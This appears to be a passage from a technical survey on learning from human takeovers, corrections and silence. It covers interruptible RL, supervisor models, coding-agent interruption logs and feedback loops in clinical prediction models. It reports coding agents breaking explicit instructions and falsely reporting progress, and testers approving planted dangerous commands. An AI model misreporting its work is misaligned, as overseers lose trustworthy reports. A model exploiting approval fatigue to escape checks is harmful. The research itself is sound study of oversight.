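Designers can get Q-learning to pass both of Leike and colleagues' tests by choosing whether it updates the value of the proposed or the executed action. In the off-switch test, they can update the executed action, so that the learned values do not account for the supervisor's overrides. In the whisky test, they can update the action the learner selected before a random movement replaced it. Q-learning then treats the random movements as part of the environment's response to that action and learns to avoid the whisky. Langlois and Everitt point out that this works only when the modification depends on the learner's action probabilities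 in the current state, and not when a supervisor inspects the rest of the policy.

The designer has to choose how the system treats overridden actions because the logged data can't determine the right choice. A worn motor that turns a third of "left" commands into "straight" produces the same data as a supervisor who changes them at the same rate. The robot should normally account for the wear when planning, since the motor will still be worn tomorrow, but not for a supervisor who will be present only during training.

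Scheduled interruptions are a less clear case. Orseau and Armstrong consider a robot that someone switches off every night at 2 a.m. The robot should not resist, but it should finish or secure its work beforehand, so it needs to take the interruption into account. They suggest that such interruptions may require a completely different solution.

### Using takeovers without letting them spread

Leaving takeovers out of the values also discards information, since a person who takes over usually has a reason. Robotics researchers therefore try to use takeovers while limiting how much they affect the values of earlier states. Many of their systems have a critic that estimates values and an actor that chooses actions.

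By default, the actor may learn little from an override. *Efficient Soft Actor-Critic with LLM-Based Action-Level Guidance for Continuous Control* (2026) analyzes policy-gradient methods, which adjust the actor directly to make rewarding actions more likely. When an override completely replaces the actor's action, that step contributes nothing to the adjustment. The actor can therefore remain unreliable in the states where overrides are most frequent.

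One option is to treat takeovers as bad outcomes. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes an earlier method, RLIF, which assigns a negative reward at the start of each takeover. This avoids assuming that the human's corrections are nearly optimal. But like any reward, the penalty spreads backward through the values of earlier states, so the robot learns to avoid whatever tends to precede a takeover.

Q-OIL, the method that Teegavarapu and colleagues propose, instead gives a bonus b to every step that the human controls. The bonus encourages the robot to explore where the human led it, without treating the corrections as perfect. With a single critic, the bonus could make a mistake that triggers a takeover more valuable than success. Suppose success earns a reward of 1, the bonus is 0.5 and γ is 0.9. Once the robot has learned to copy the human's actions, the bonuses alone could make the start of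 a ten-step takeover worth about 3.3. The mistake that led to the takeover would then be worth about 2.9, nearly three times as much as completing the task.

Q-OIL prevents this with two critics:

task critic's target = R + γ·Q_task(s′, a′)

optimistic critic's target = R + bonus + γ·Q_task(s′, a′)

The actor follows the optimistic critic, with a small added incentive to imitate the corrections. Both targets take the value of the next state from the task critic, which never receives a bonus. The start of the takeover therefore gains only 0.5, and the mistake before it gains nothing. Both targets also draw a′ from the robot's own policy, as virtual Sarsa does, so neither accounts for future takeovers.

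In simulation, Q-OIL's success rate was stable for bonuses from 0.01 to 0.5, but with a single critic it fell as the bonus grew. Teegavarapu and colleagues then had four people supervise six methods on two simulated tasks, and Q-OIL did best. Two off-policy methods, RLIF and one that simply stored the corrections with the rest of the data, failed to learn within the allotted steps. A method with good long-run guarantees may therefore still learn too slowly to be useful.

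Q-OIL also improved a pretrained two-armed robot. The robot completed a bag-packing task in 15 of 30 trials, compared with none for the best alternative, and a pouring task in 7 of 10 trials, compared with 3. People controlled the robot for a smaller share of training on both tasks.

Teegavarapu and colleagues argue that the bonus causes no lasting bias, because takeovers become rarer and bonus steps make up a shrinking share of the data. This is plausible if the robot later tries the same actions itself, without a bonus. But if only the human takes an action in a given state, every record of that action in that state includes the bonus, and its estimated value stays too high.

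WHIRL, a method for a robot hand with 16 joints, uses takeovers as warnings. Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?*, train a model to predict whether the operator will take over at the next step. They keep this prediction out of the critic's target and give it to the actor as a penalty:

actor's extra score = predicted reward − 1.0·(chance that the episode ends) − 0.4·(chance of a takeover) − 1.0·(model uncertainty)

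WHIRL puts the penalty for a predicted takeover in the actor's score rather than in the reward, because the prediction describes the operator's behavior, which reflects habit and attention as well as danger. With WHIRL's discount factor of 0.97, a penalty in the reward would still carry 54% of its weight in the value of an action 20 steps earlier. In the actor's score, it applies only to the action just before the predicted takeover.

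On a drawer-opening task, the operator controlled 1.8% of recent steps at the end of training with WHIRL, compared with 11.3% for a similar method without the predictive model. This is weak evidence on its own, because each method was trained only once, and the same operator supervised every run and knew which method was running. Yin and colleagues had the operator follow a fixed rule for when to take over, which reduces the risk of bias but doesn't remove it.

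Tests with takeovers disabled are more convincing. WHIRL opened the drawer in 19 of 20 trials and the other method opened it in 15, but this difference could be due to chance. On three picking tasks with 30 trials each, WHIRL succeeded 30, 29 and 27 times, while the other method succeeded 25, 23 and 18 times. When Yin and colleagues removed only the takeover penalty, the robot needed human help for longer on both tasks they tested, so the prediction itself seems to have contributed.

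WHIRL leaves predicted takeovers out of its values, but its actor is designed to avoid actions predicted to trigger one. This avoidance is useful as long as the operator takes over only to prevent failures. If the operator is overcautious, the robot will learn some of that caution too, and Yin and colleagues say that changing operators may require recalibration.

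## Estimating the supervisor's standards from corrections

An overcautious operator watching a good robot may take over as often as a sensible operator watching a bad one. To tell these cases apart, developers need a model of the supervisor, which is a rule that links what the supervisor thinks of the learner's behavior to the corrections in the log. Researchers have proposed several models, and developers can infer different standards from the same log depending on which one they use.

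### Four models

TAMER and COACH are methods for training a learner with praise and criticism, and they interpret the same comment differently. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021), in *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, explain that TAMER assumes a supervisor with an ideal policy in mind, who scores each action by its value under that policy:

feedback on action a in state s ≈ Q_H(s, a)

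Q_H(s, a) is the reward, by the supervisor's standards, that would follow from taking action a in state s and then behaving ideally. The learner fits an estimate to all the scores so far and picks the action with the highest estimate. A given mistake in a given situation should earn the same score throughout training.

COACH, which MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, introduced, treats the score as a comment on improvement:

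feedback = Q_π(s, a) − V_π(s)

Q_π(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and then following the learner's current policy π. V_π(s) is the average value of the actions that π would choose in s. The supervisor praises an action that improves on the learner's usual behavior, even if a better action exists.

Other models describe takeovers. Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, point out that people who oversee a robot usually have to decide before they see its next action. They therefore compare what they would do with what they expect the robot to do, and take over if the gain is worth the effort:

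P(takeover) = Φ((D − c)/s)

D is the value of the supervisor's action minus the expected value of the robot's, c is a threshold that reflects the burden of stepping in, and s is the noise in the decision. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half when D = c. Statisticians call this a probit model. The full version averages over the actions the supervisor might choose.

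The model that Teegavarapu and colleagues propose alongside Q-OIL makes takeovers depend on recent progress:

P(takeover) = α if V*(now) − V*(k steps ago) < δ, and β otherwise

V* is the value of a state under a reference policy. When progress over the last k steps falls below δ, the chance of a takeover is α, which is larger than β.

Suppose a delivery robot can take a clear corridor, a crowded one or a blocked one, worth 3, 2 and 0 to its supervisor. Today it takes the crowded one. The table shows what each model predicts for two robots with different habits, using c = 1 and s = 0.5 for MILE.

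| Prediction | Robot that usually takes the blocked corridor | Robot that usually takes the clear corridor |
|---|---|---|
| TAMER: feedback | 2 | 2 |
| COACH: feedback | 2 | −1 |
| MILE: chance of a takeover | Almost 100% | 2.3% |
| Q-OIL: chance of a takeover | α if progress has stalled, otherwise β | α if progress has stalled, otherwise β |

For the robot with the bad habit, MILE predicts that the supervisor will almost certainly take over, while COACH predicts that the supervisor will praise what the robot was about to do. A supervisor could do either, depending on whether they act on a forecast of the robot's behavior or wait to see what it does.

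### Feedback that changes with the learner

MacGlashan and colleagues tested TAMER's assumption by asking online workers to train a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing green squares. The workers scored each step from −50 to 50. In the first two runs, some workers saw the dog walk straight through the green squares, some saw a safe detour, and some saw the best route. In the third run, they all saw it take the detour.

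| Behavior in the first two runs | Average score for the first step of the detour |
|---|---|
| Crossed the green squares | 9.8 |
| Took the detour | −18.3 |
| Took the best route | −10.8 |

The workers praised or punished the same step depending on what the dog had done before, which is strong evidence that they did not judge each action by a fixed standard. The evidence for COACH's exact formula is weaker. The formula gives zero to a dog that repeats its usual detour and the lowest score to one that abandons the best route. But workers clearly punished the repeated detour, and their average feedback, negative in both cases, did not differ significantly between the two. Perhaps workers who had already criticized the detour twice expected the dog to have stopped taking it.

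Using the wrong model can reverse the effect of a comment. In a demonstration MacGlashan and colleagues designed to show this, a trainer gave a small wheeled robot many quick rewards for staying still when a ball was in view, then taught it to move forward when a cylinder was. With both objects in view, the robot correctly stayed still, received a single reward, and then drove forward. TAMER had treated the single reward as a low score, which pulled its estimate for staying below its estimate for moving. Under COACH, any reward for staying makes staying more likely.

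Developers who only want good behavior may not need to know which feedback scheme a trainer uses. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (Shah, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) modifies COACH and proves that the new version converges under three schemes: the immediate reward of an action, a 1 for the intended action and a 0 for any other, and the improvement over current behavior. The proofs assume that the trainer applies one scheme consistently, but they don't identify which one. A developer who wants to predict the trainer's reaction to a new robot still has to find out.

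### What people did when they could take over

The eight-person study by Teegavarapu and colleagues, which linked takeovers to stalled progress, also measured how good the corrections were. The participants had experience steering robots remotely. Over 24 training runs, they controlled about 40,000 of the 200,000 logged steps.

The researchers scored each action by dividing the number of steps to the goal after it by the number after the best available action, so the best action scores 1 and worse ones score higher. Human demonstrations averaged 1.91, and corrections averaged 3.16. In 83% of takeovers, the robot made slower progress than the reference policy would have achieved, and in 30% it ended up further from the goal.

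The share of corrections in which the person's action scored higher than the robot's ranged from 52% to 70% across the eight participants, so a correction is only moderate evidence that the robot was doing something wrong. By this measure, a learner that treated every correction as proof of a better action would be wrong at least 30% of the time.

All of these scores depend on value functions that the researchers trained for each task. These functions can be inaccurate in situations that the reference policy rarely encountered, so some of the apparent loss may be error in the value estimates. The paper also says that participants intervened when they judged that the robot was failing or making too little progress. If the instructions to participants used that wording, they could explain part of the link between takeovers and stalled progress.

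Still, the progress rule did well in a comparison with real supervisors. Teegavarapu and colleagues ranked six training methods by how well they worked under each type of simulated supervisor, then compared each ranking with one from four real supervisors. The rankings matched exactly when the simulated supervisors followed the progress rule, but not when they reacted to the quality of single actions or took over at random.

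### Scale and threshold

Takeovers don't determine the model's parameters, even when the model is right. In MILE's formula, suppose D = 2, c = 1 and s = 0.5. Then (2 − 1)/0.5 is 2, and the supervisor takes over with probability Φ(2), or 97.7%. Doubling all three parameters gives (4 − 2)/1, which is still 2. A supervisor who cares twice as much about everything, including the effort of stepping in, would therefore take over with the same probability if their decisions were also twice as noisy.

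Setting s = 0.5 fixes the unit but leaves a second ambiguity, because the takeover probability depends on D and c only through their difference. Suppose the supervisor takes over 97.7% of the time in one kind of situation, 50% in another and 15.9% in a third. With c = 1, the value gaps D are 2, 1 and 0.5, so the supervisor would have done better than the learner in all three. With c = 0, the gaps are 1, 0 and −0.5, so the learner equals the supervisor in the second situation and does better in the third. The log can therefore be used to compare the situations, but not to determine in which of them the learner has anything to improve.

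The same thing happens over time. If the takeover rate falls from 97.7% to 15.9% over a year, the learner may have improved, with D falling from 2 to 0.5 while c stayed at 1. Or the supervisor may have become laxer, with c rising from 1 to 2.5 while D stayed at 2. Both explanations give (D − c)/s = −1. Developers who took the fall as proof of progress would risk the same kind of error as in the −1/K estimate, where the supervisor's behavior was mistaken for a property of the vehicle.

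Korkmaz and Bıyık had to set the scale by hand. They used c = 3 and s = 1 for a game about landing a spacecraft, and c = 150 and s = 200 for a simulated robot that presses a button. The threshold c is fifty times as high for the button, but the supervisor is more willing to step in. When the supervisor's action and the robot's are equally good, the formula gives a 23% chance of a takeover for the button, compared with 0.1% in the game. In the simulations, they tuned c to keep the share of interventions below 30%, so its value shouldn't be read as a measure of effort.

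In another test, ten people supervised a real robot arm as it put an octagonal block through a matching hole, and they intervened about 30 to 40% of the time. The model predicted these interventions better than a neural network trained on earlier rounds, and better than always predicting no intervention. This supports the form of the model, but no test of this kind can confirm the scale, because doubling D, c and s would leave the predictions unchanged.

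The supervisor's choices after taking over can help estimate c and s. MILE assumes that people choose actions with probability proportional to the exponential of their value, so the logarithm of the ratio between two choice frequencies is the difference in value. If a supervisor picks one of two actions 88% of the time, that action is worth ln(0.88/0.12) ≈ 2 more than the other. If the split in a second situation is 62% to 38%, the difference is about 0.5. Suppose that in both situations the learner always takes the worse action, the supervisor expects this, and a takeover would replace it with the better one. If the supervisor takes over 97.7% of the time in the first situation and 15.9% in the second, then (2 − c)/s = 2 and (0.5 − c)/s = −1, so s = 0.5 and c = 1.

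This solution depends on the assumption that links choices to values. Someone who grasps from the left 88% of the time may simply have a habit, which the calculation would misinterpret as a strong preference. The solution also requires the supervisor's expectations of the robot to be accurate, as Korkmaz and Bıyık acknowledge. A person who hasn't noticed that the robot has improved will keep taking over, because D depends on what they expect the robot to do.

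### What silence means

Most steps in a supervised log contain no correction. MILE shares the common assumption that this means approval. But the supervisor may also have been looking elsewhere, or have noticed a fault that wasn't worth the trouble of correcting. If q is the probability that the supervisor is paying attention, then

P(no takeover) = 1 − q·Φ((D − c)/s)

A third explanation for the fall from 97.7% to 15.9% is that the supervisor now watches only 16% of the time, while the learner and the threshold are unchanged.

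How much a learner should conclude from silence depends heavily on q. Suppose 10% of a robot's actions are bad, and the supervisor never overrides a good one. If the supervisor catches 97.7% of bad actions, only 0.3% of the uncorrected actions are bad. If the supervisor catches 13.6%, the figure is 8.8%, which is so close to the original 10% that the learner can conclude almost nothing from silence.

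Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study of 1,053 paid testers who had to approve commands from Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic was arguing for replacing these requests with an automated check, and the testers may have had less reason to be careful because they were not working on their own code. Still, better commands are unlikely to explain the fall within sessions, because the planted ones were always dangerous.

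These testers each clicked to approve rather than staying silent. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the problem approval fatigue. Anthropic found that ordinary users approved 97% of requests to run a command but rejected 39% of the plans that the agent proposed. Most commands are probably harmless, and a plan gives people more to disagree with. But a developer who estimated users' standards from command approvals alone would conclude that they accept nearly everything.

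People also leave robots alone when something is visibly wrong. In held-out data from Teegavarapu and colleagues, people took over at about 8.4% of the points tested. The progress rule caught 61% of these takeovers, compared with 45% for a rule based on the quality of the current action, but only 17.5% of its alarms were correct. If the rule raises an alarm whenever progress stalls, people took over at about 17.5% of stalled points and 5% of the others, so they usually let a stalled robot continue. Some may have been waiting to see whether it would recover, which MILE's formula can't represent because it uses only the current state.

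Algorithms differ in how they treat a missing comment. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (Arumugam, Lee and colleagues, 2019) records it as zero, which by itself leaves the policy unchanged. In one of the schemes Shah and colleagues study, a zero means the action was wrong. In MILE, a missing comment counts in the action's favor. None of these interpretations fits every trainer. Zhang and colleagues describe research in which some trainers mostly rewarded good actions and ignored bad ones, others mostly punished, and some did very little. In another experiment they describe, researchers changed what silence meant by telling trainers how the learner would interpret it. The learner did well only if its interpretation matched the instructions.

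Reaction time also makes it uncertain which action a correction refers to. People typically react 0.2 to 0.8 seconds after the event they are judging, according to research that MacGlashan and colleagues cite. Their robot chose an action every 33 milliseconds, so a comment could refer to any of roughly 20 actions. They assigned each comment to the action six steps earlier and spread part of its effect over the steps before that. Without some adjustment for the delay, the learner would attach criticism to the wrong action and treat the one being criticized as approved.

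### When users interrupt coding agents

The largest public records of people correcting AI systems now come from coding agents. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who agreed to share their logs. Users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns. In about 46%, they objected after it had finished, by correcting it, rejecting its work or reporting a failure. A learner that counted only interruptions would therefore miss about nine in ten of the turns in which users objected.

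The interruption rate stayed stable even as users' habits changed. The share of sessions in which the agent wrote nearly all the committed code rose from under 20% to over 50% in eight months. Users kept 65% of the agent's code in those sessions, compared with 56% in sessions where the user and the agent both wrote code. Baumann and colleagues caution that the higher figure could reflect better output or less scrutiny.

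They also measured security flaws with an automated scanner, which doesn't depend on the user's attention. It found 0.47 new flaws per 1,000 lines in the commits written almost entirely by the agent, and 0.15 in the shared ones. The two kinds of session may involve different tasks, so this doesn't prove that users were less careful, but it does show that the code was not safer where users accepted more of it.

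A higher interruption rate is also hard to interpret. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes Anthropic's data on how Claude Code users change with experience. New users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. Over the same range, interruptions rise from about 5% to 9% of work steps. Anthropic's explanation is that beginners check each action beforehand and rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. If that is right, corrections and silence both mean different things as a user gains experience, even if the user's standards stay the same.

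Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 20,574 sessions in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* and found that misalignment became less frequent over time. They counted a failure only if the user objected to it in the conversation. The count left out failures where users silently discarded the agent's work or fixed it themselves, so a change in how often users object would look like a change in the agents.

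Violations of explicit instructions and false reports of progress also made up a growing share of complaints. Agents may have improved faster in other respects, but a higher threshold for complaining can have a similar effect. With s = 0.5, raising the threshold c from 1 to 1.5 lowers the chance of a takeover from 97.7% to 84.1% where the value gap is 2, and from 15.9% to 2.3% where it is 0.5. Minor complaints therefore nearly vanish while serious ones continue. If users mind broken instructions more than clumsy code, greater tolerance alone could have increased the share of complaints about broken instructions.

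*SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) uses such logs to simulate the users themselves. Language models infer what a user wanted in a session, what made a result acceptable and what prompted each request. Part of the evidence is work that the user implicitly accepted, but the user's silence may not have meant approval. To test the method, the paper replays 89 sessions with two agents, one told to repeat the actions the user had objected to and the other told to avoid them. A faithful simulated user should respond more favorably to the second agent. That agent did better in 52 sessions and worse in 23, a clear improvement on three rival simulators, whose results did not differ significantly from chance.

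That test covers actions for which the log contains the real user's opinion. The simulated users were less reliable elsewhere. In 52% of replays, they asked for at least one piece of extra work, such as another round of checks, that the real user had never requested.

### Less information from a better learner

As a learner improves, its supervisor has less to correct, and each step contributes less information about the supervisor's standards. With z = (D − c)/s and φ for the height of the normal curve, the Fisher information about the threshold c in one step is

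information = φ(z)² / (s²·Φ(z)·(1 − Φ(z)))

The table shows how many steps developers need to estimate c with a standard error of 0.05 if they already know D and s. The figures are for an attentive supervisor with c = 1 and s = 0.5.

| Value gap D | Takeover rate | Steps needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 97.7% | 760 |
| 1 | 50% | 160 |
| 0.5 | 15.9% | 230 |
| 0 | 2.3% | 760 |
| −0.5 | 0.13% | 6,900 |

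The most informative cases are those where the supervisor is about as likely to correct the learner as not. When the learner does slightly better than the supervisor would, estimating the threshold takes more than forty times as many steps.

A loss of attention also becomes harder to detect. If the supervisor starts watching only half the time, the takeover rate with D = 2 drops from 97.7% to 48.9%, which developers would notice within a handful of steps. With D = 0, it drops from 2.3% to 1.1%, and they would need about 1,000 steps before and after the change to detect it with reasonable confidence. The supervisor could therefore stop paying attention just as the learner came to seem trustworthy, with little change in the log.

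Under COACH's model, feedback fades for a similar reason. Once the learner always takes the best action, that action is no longer an improvement on its usual behavior, so the formula gives zero. Trainers do comment less as training goes on, but MacGlashan and colleagues note that fatigue may be the cause. The virtual dog results matter as evidence because the sign of a score changed with the dog's past behavior, which fatigue doesn't explain.

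### Breaking the ties

To separate these explanations, developers need evidence that moves or measures one unknown at a time.

Repeated test cases hold D fixed. If developers suspect that the fall from 97.7% to 15.9% wasn't caused by the learner, they can show the supervisor the old learner's behavior again, in a setting where it can do no harm. A takeover rate near 97.7% would mean that the learner has improved, while a rate near 15.9% would mean that the supervisor has changed. Anthropic's planted commands work this way and show that the testers' reactions changed during a session, but not whether the testers had stopped reading or had read the command and not made the effort to object.

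Records of attention can distinguish those two cases. Developers can estimate q with an eye tracker, or with a log of whether the request was on screen long enough to read. They can then calculate the takeover rate from the moments when the supervisor was watching. These records are imperfect because a person can look at a screen without thinking about what it shows.

A known change in cost sets the scale for the estimates. Suppose each takeover starts to cost the supervisor an extra 0.5, on the same scale as the value of the task, and the takeover rate falls from 97.7% to 84.1%. Raising c by 0.5 has reduced (D − c)/s from 2 to 1, so s must be 0.5. The difference between D and the original threshold is then 1, but D could be 2 with a threshold of 1, or 1 with a threshold of 0. Finding D also requires knowing the full cost of a takeover, including effort and interruption, which is harder to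 measure than a fee.

Independent ratings can provide D directly. A rater compares the learner's action with the supervisor's while away from the controls, without having to decide whether to step in. If the rated gap is 2, the threshold in this example is 1. The supervisor is the best rater, since someone else might apply different standards. But people tend to judge a recording differently once they know how it ended, so the rater should judge the moment of the decision without being shown the outcome.

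## Recovering outcomes that corrections prevented or concealed

A rater can judge an overridden action without knowing how it would have ended, but a system that learns to predict failures needs that outcome, and a successful correction keeps it from being observed. Most of the evidence on this problem comes from medicine, where hospitals use models to warn that a patient may deteriorate. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that predicts a dangerous fall in blood pressure within six hours in patients with sepsis. Doctors see a high prediction and give fluids and hydrocortisone. If the treatment works, the log contains a warning followed by normal blood pressure, which looks the same as a false alarm.

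### Retraining on treated cases

Suppose a model flags 1,000 cases, of which 40% would fail if left alone. Staff treat 80% of them, chosen without regard to risk, and treatment prevents 75% of failures. The 200 untreated cases produce 80 failures. The 800 treated cases would have produced 320, but treatment reduces this to 80. The record therefore contains 160 failures, a rate of 16%.

That figure correctly describes how these cases turn out under current care. But if developers retrain the model on outcomes alone and staff read the new prediction as the risk of doing nothing, cases that fail 40% of the time without help will look fairly safe.

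To follow a second round, suppose the flagged cases are of two equally common types, A and B, with untreated risks of 50% and 30%. The model flags any type with a predicted risk above 15%, and nobody treats unflagged cases. Treatment cuts each flagged type's recorded failure rate by 60%, to 20% for A and 12% for B, so the retrained model stops flagging B. Developers then retrain it again, using only data from the latest round.

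| Round | Predicted risk of A | Predicted risk of B | Flagged | Failures per 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | 30% | A and B | 160 |
| Second | 20% | 12% | A only | 250 |
| Third | 20% | 30% | A and B | 160 |

The returning failures put B back on the list, but only after 90 extra failures, and the next retraining will drop it again. In the third round the model also ranks the two types in the wrong order, so if staff could treat only half of the cases and started with the highest predictions, they would choose the wrong half.

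Adding a column that records whether each case was treated would make the treatment's effect visible. In the first round, 40% of untreated cases fail, compared with 10% of treated ones, so treatment lowers the failure rate by 30 percentage points. Comparing the two rates is enough here only because staff ignored risk when choosing whom to treat, which doctors rarely do.

### Evidence from hospitals

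In 2023, Akhil Vaid and colleagues simulated such feedback using data from 130,000 intensive-care admissions. Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?* describes their three scenarios, and ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* gives the results. In the first scenario, the researchers retrained a model that predicted death once, after its predictions had influenced care. The model lost between 9% and 39% of its specificity, the share of survivors it correctly left unflagged.

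Lower specificity means more false alarms, whereas the retrained model in the example above missed cases. Both can happen when a model gets worse at separating high-risk from low-risk patients. Its developers can keep the old threshold and miss more high-risk patients, or lower it and flag more people who were never in danger.

The other two scenarios involved a second model. When the hospital first used a model for acute kidney injury, a mortality model built afterwards lost 8% to 15% of its specificity. Preventing one complication had changed how patients' early signs related to a later outcome that the first model didn't predict. When both models ran at once, each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%. HealthDay (2023) reports the same loss after retraining, and that the researchers concluded no way of updating the models preserved performance in every setting.

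These ranges come from simulated reactions to predictions, so a hospital can't use them to forecast its own losses. Vaid and colleagues recommended simulating each updating strategy at each site and tracking which patients' care the predictions had influenced.

Real hospital logs are harder to interpret, because performance also changes for other reasons. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* (Davis, Walsh and Matheny, 2022) describes two models at Vanderbilt University Medical Center. One predicted readmissions within 30 days. Towards the end of a four-year period, actual readmissions may have started to fall relative to the predictions, which could mean that the hospital was preventing more of them or that the model was becoming less accurate. The other model predicted suicidal thoughts and attempts. The number of patients staff would have to screen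 to find one true case rose from a typical 19 to 136 just after the hospital began applying the model to a much broader population, but it was only 22 among the kind of patients the model had originally covered.

Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, isolated the effect of treatment by leaving a published model unchanged and altering only the outcomes. When the model flagged an untreated patient, they added a treatment with some probability. If that patient had deteriorated, they then erased the deterioration with a second probability. As both probabilities rose, the model's AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.24.

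The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who deteriorates has a higher score than one who does not, so guessing gives 0.5. An AUC of 0.24 would normally suggest that the model ranks patients almost backwards. Here, effective treatment had prevented deterioration among patients with high scores, so most of the patients who still deteriorated had low scores. A hospital that judged the model by its AUC might switch off warnings that were preventing deterioration.

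### Predictions that stay accurate while patients do worse

A model can also look better after deployment because it has harmed people. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with palliative radiotherapy for end-stage cancer. A medical center wants to reduce overtreatment, so it reserves radiotherapy for the patients with the longest predicted survival. The model correctly predicts longer survival for patients with slow-growing tumors, but fast-growing tumors respond better to radiotherapy. The center therefore treats the patients who gain nothing and turns away those who would have benefited.

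Suppose half of the patients have slow-growing tumors, and 60% of these patients survive for six months with or without radiotherapy. Among the others, 40% survive with it and 20% without. When everyone receives radiotherapy, half of all patients survive and the AUC is 0.60. Under the new policy, only 40% survive, but the AUC rises to 0.71 because the difference in survival between the two groups is larger.

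Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that harmful models of this kind exist even in a simple setting with one yes-or-no feature and an unchanging mix of patients. The center previously treated everyone or no one, and now treats only one of the two groups. Because only one group's treatment changes, the direction in which the AUC moves is enough to tell whether the change was harmful.

| Who receives treatment now | Who received it before | If the AUC rose | If the AUC fell |
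|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a good predicted outcome | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients with a good predicted outcome | No one | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at high predicted risk | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at high predicted risk | No one | Harm | Benefit |

The last row covers the warning systems above, where a falling AUC is a good sign. In numerical experiments, harmful models sometimes raised the AUC by more than 0.1 even when treatment effects were not extreme. Van Amsterdam and colleagues offer the table to look for past harm after a hospital has deployed a model without proper testing. They don't recommend it for evaluating new models. Real treatment policies are also seldom as uniform as "everyone" or "no one".

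Checking calibration, the agreement between predicted and actual rates, would have exposed the radiotherapy problem, because the model predicted 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumors and only 20% survived. But calibration isn't a suitable goal either. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is well calibrated both before and after deployment, its deployment either left treatment unchanged or changed it only where treatment makes no difference. A useful warning system should therefore lose calibration after deployment, because fewer failures occur than it predicted.

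Retraining can make a self-fulfilling prediction permanent. Balcarcel and colleagues describe a hypothetical hospital that withholds ECMO, a therapy in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, from anyone whose predicted chance of survival is below 10%. The model predicts a 9% chance of survival for a patient with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant, so the patient doesn't receive ECMO and dies. After retraining on such cases, the model predicts 0%.

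In the two-type example, wrongly dropping B brought back its failures, which corrected the prediction. Nothing comparable happens here. ECMO might improve enough to save these patients, but we can't learn this from the log as long as none of them receive it.

### Weighting the untreated cases

To repair a prediction, developers have to estimate how often treated cases would have failed without treatment. One way is to use the outcomes of similar untreated cases.

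Suppose staff treat 90% of type A and 70% of type B, still 80% overall. Of the 1,000 cases, 50 of type A go untreated and 25 of those fail, while 150 of type B go untreated and 45 of those fail. That is 70 failures in 200 untreated cases, or 35%, which is too low because type A, the riskier type, is underrepresented among them.

1. Estimate the probability that a case of each type goes untreated: 10% for A and 30% for B.
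2. Give each untreated case a weight of one divided by that probability, so that a case of type A counts as 10 cases and one of type B as 3.33.
3. Add up the weighted failures. This gives 25 × 10 + 45 × 3.33 = 400 per 1,000, or 40%.

Statisticians call this inverse probability weighting. It requires a log of everything that affected both the decision to treat and the outcome, so a doctor's unrecorded impression of a patient can bias the estimate. Some cases of every type must also go untreated. With 50 untreated cases of type A, the standard error of that type's failure rate is 7 percentage points. If staff treated 99% of type A cases, only five untreated cases would remain, each weighted to represent 100, and the standard error would be 22 points. If staff treated all of them, there would be no untreated cases to weight. Hospitals could guarantee some untreated cases by randomly withholding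 alerts, but Ansari and colleagues point out that this becomes ethically difficult once the alerts are part of normal care.

### Modelling the effect of treatment

If developers know how well the treatment works, they can work backwards from the treated cases to estimate the failure rate without treatment. In the original example, treatment reaches 80% of flagged cases and prevents 75% of failures in the cases it reaches, so it prevents 60% of failures among all flagged cases. The untreated rate is 16% / (1 − 0.6) = 40%. The answer depends heavily on the assumed effect. Developers would calculate 27% if they believed that treatment prevented 50% of failures, and 57% if they believed it prevented 90%.

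Developers could estimate the effect from a randomized trial or from a model of the log. In g-computation, they fit a model that predicts failure from the type of case and the treatment, then set treatment to "none" for every case and average the predictions. With predicted failure rates of 50% for A and 30% for B, this again gives 40%. G-computation shares weighting's assumption that the log contains every important reason for treating. Unlike weighting, it still returns a number when staff treat every case of type A, but that number then depends on the model's assumptions about how treatment affects A.

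Adding treatment as another input to an existing risk model is not enough. Doctors tend to treat the sickest patients, so the model may learn that treatment predicts failure, just as slowing down predicted falls for the robot on wet floors. Ansari and colleagues warn that this can make the mismatch between predictions and outcomes worse.

Their own method corrects the performance measures and leaves the model alone. It first estimates how many failures the alerts prevented, as a share of all cases:

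prevented = (effect after × share treated after) − (effect before × share treated before)

"Before" and "after" refer to deployment, and each effect is the average reduction in risk among the patients treated in that period. The subtraction is there because some patients would have received treatment without the model. The corrected measures are

failure rate among flagged cases = recorded rate + prevented / share flagged

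sensitivity = 1 − (failures in unflagged cases) / (all recorded failures + prevented)

Sensitivity is the share of failures that the model flags in advance. The failures in the second formula are also shares of all cases.

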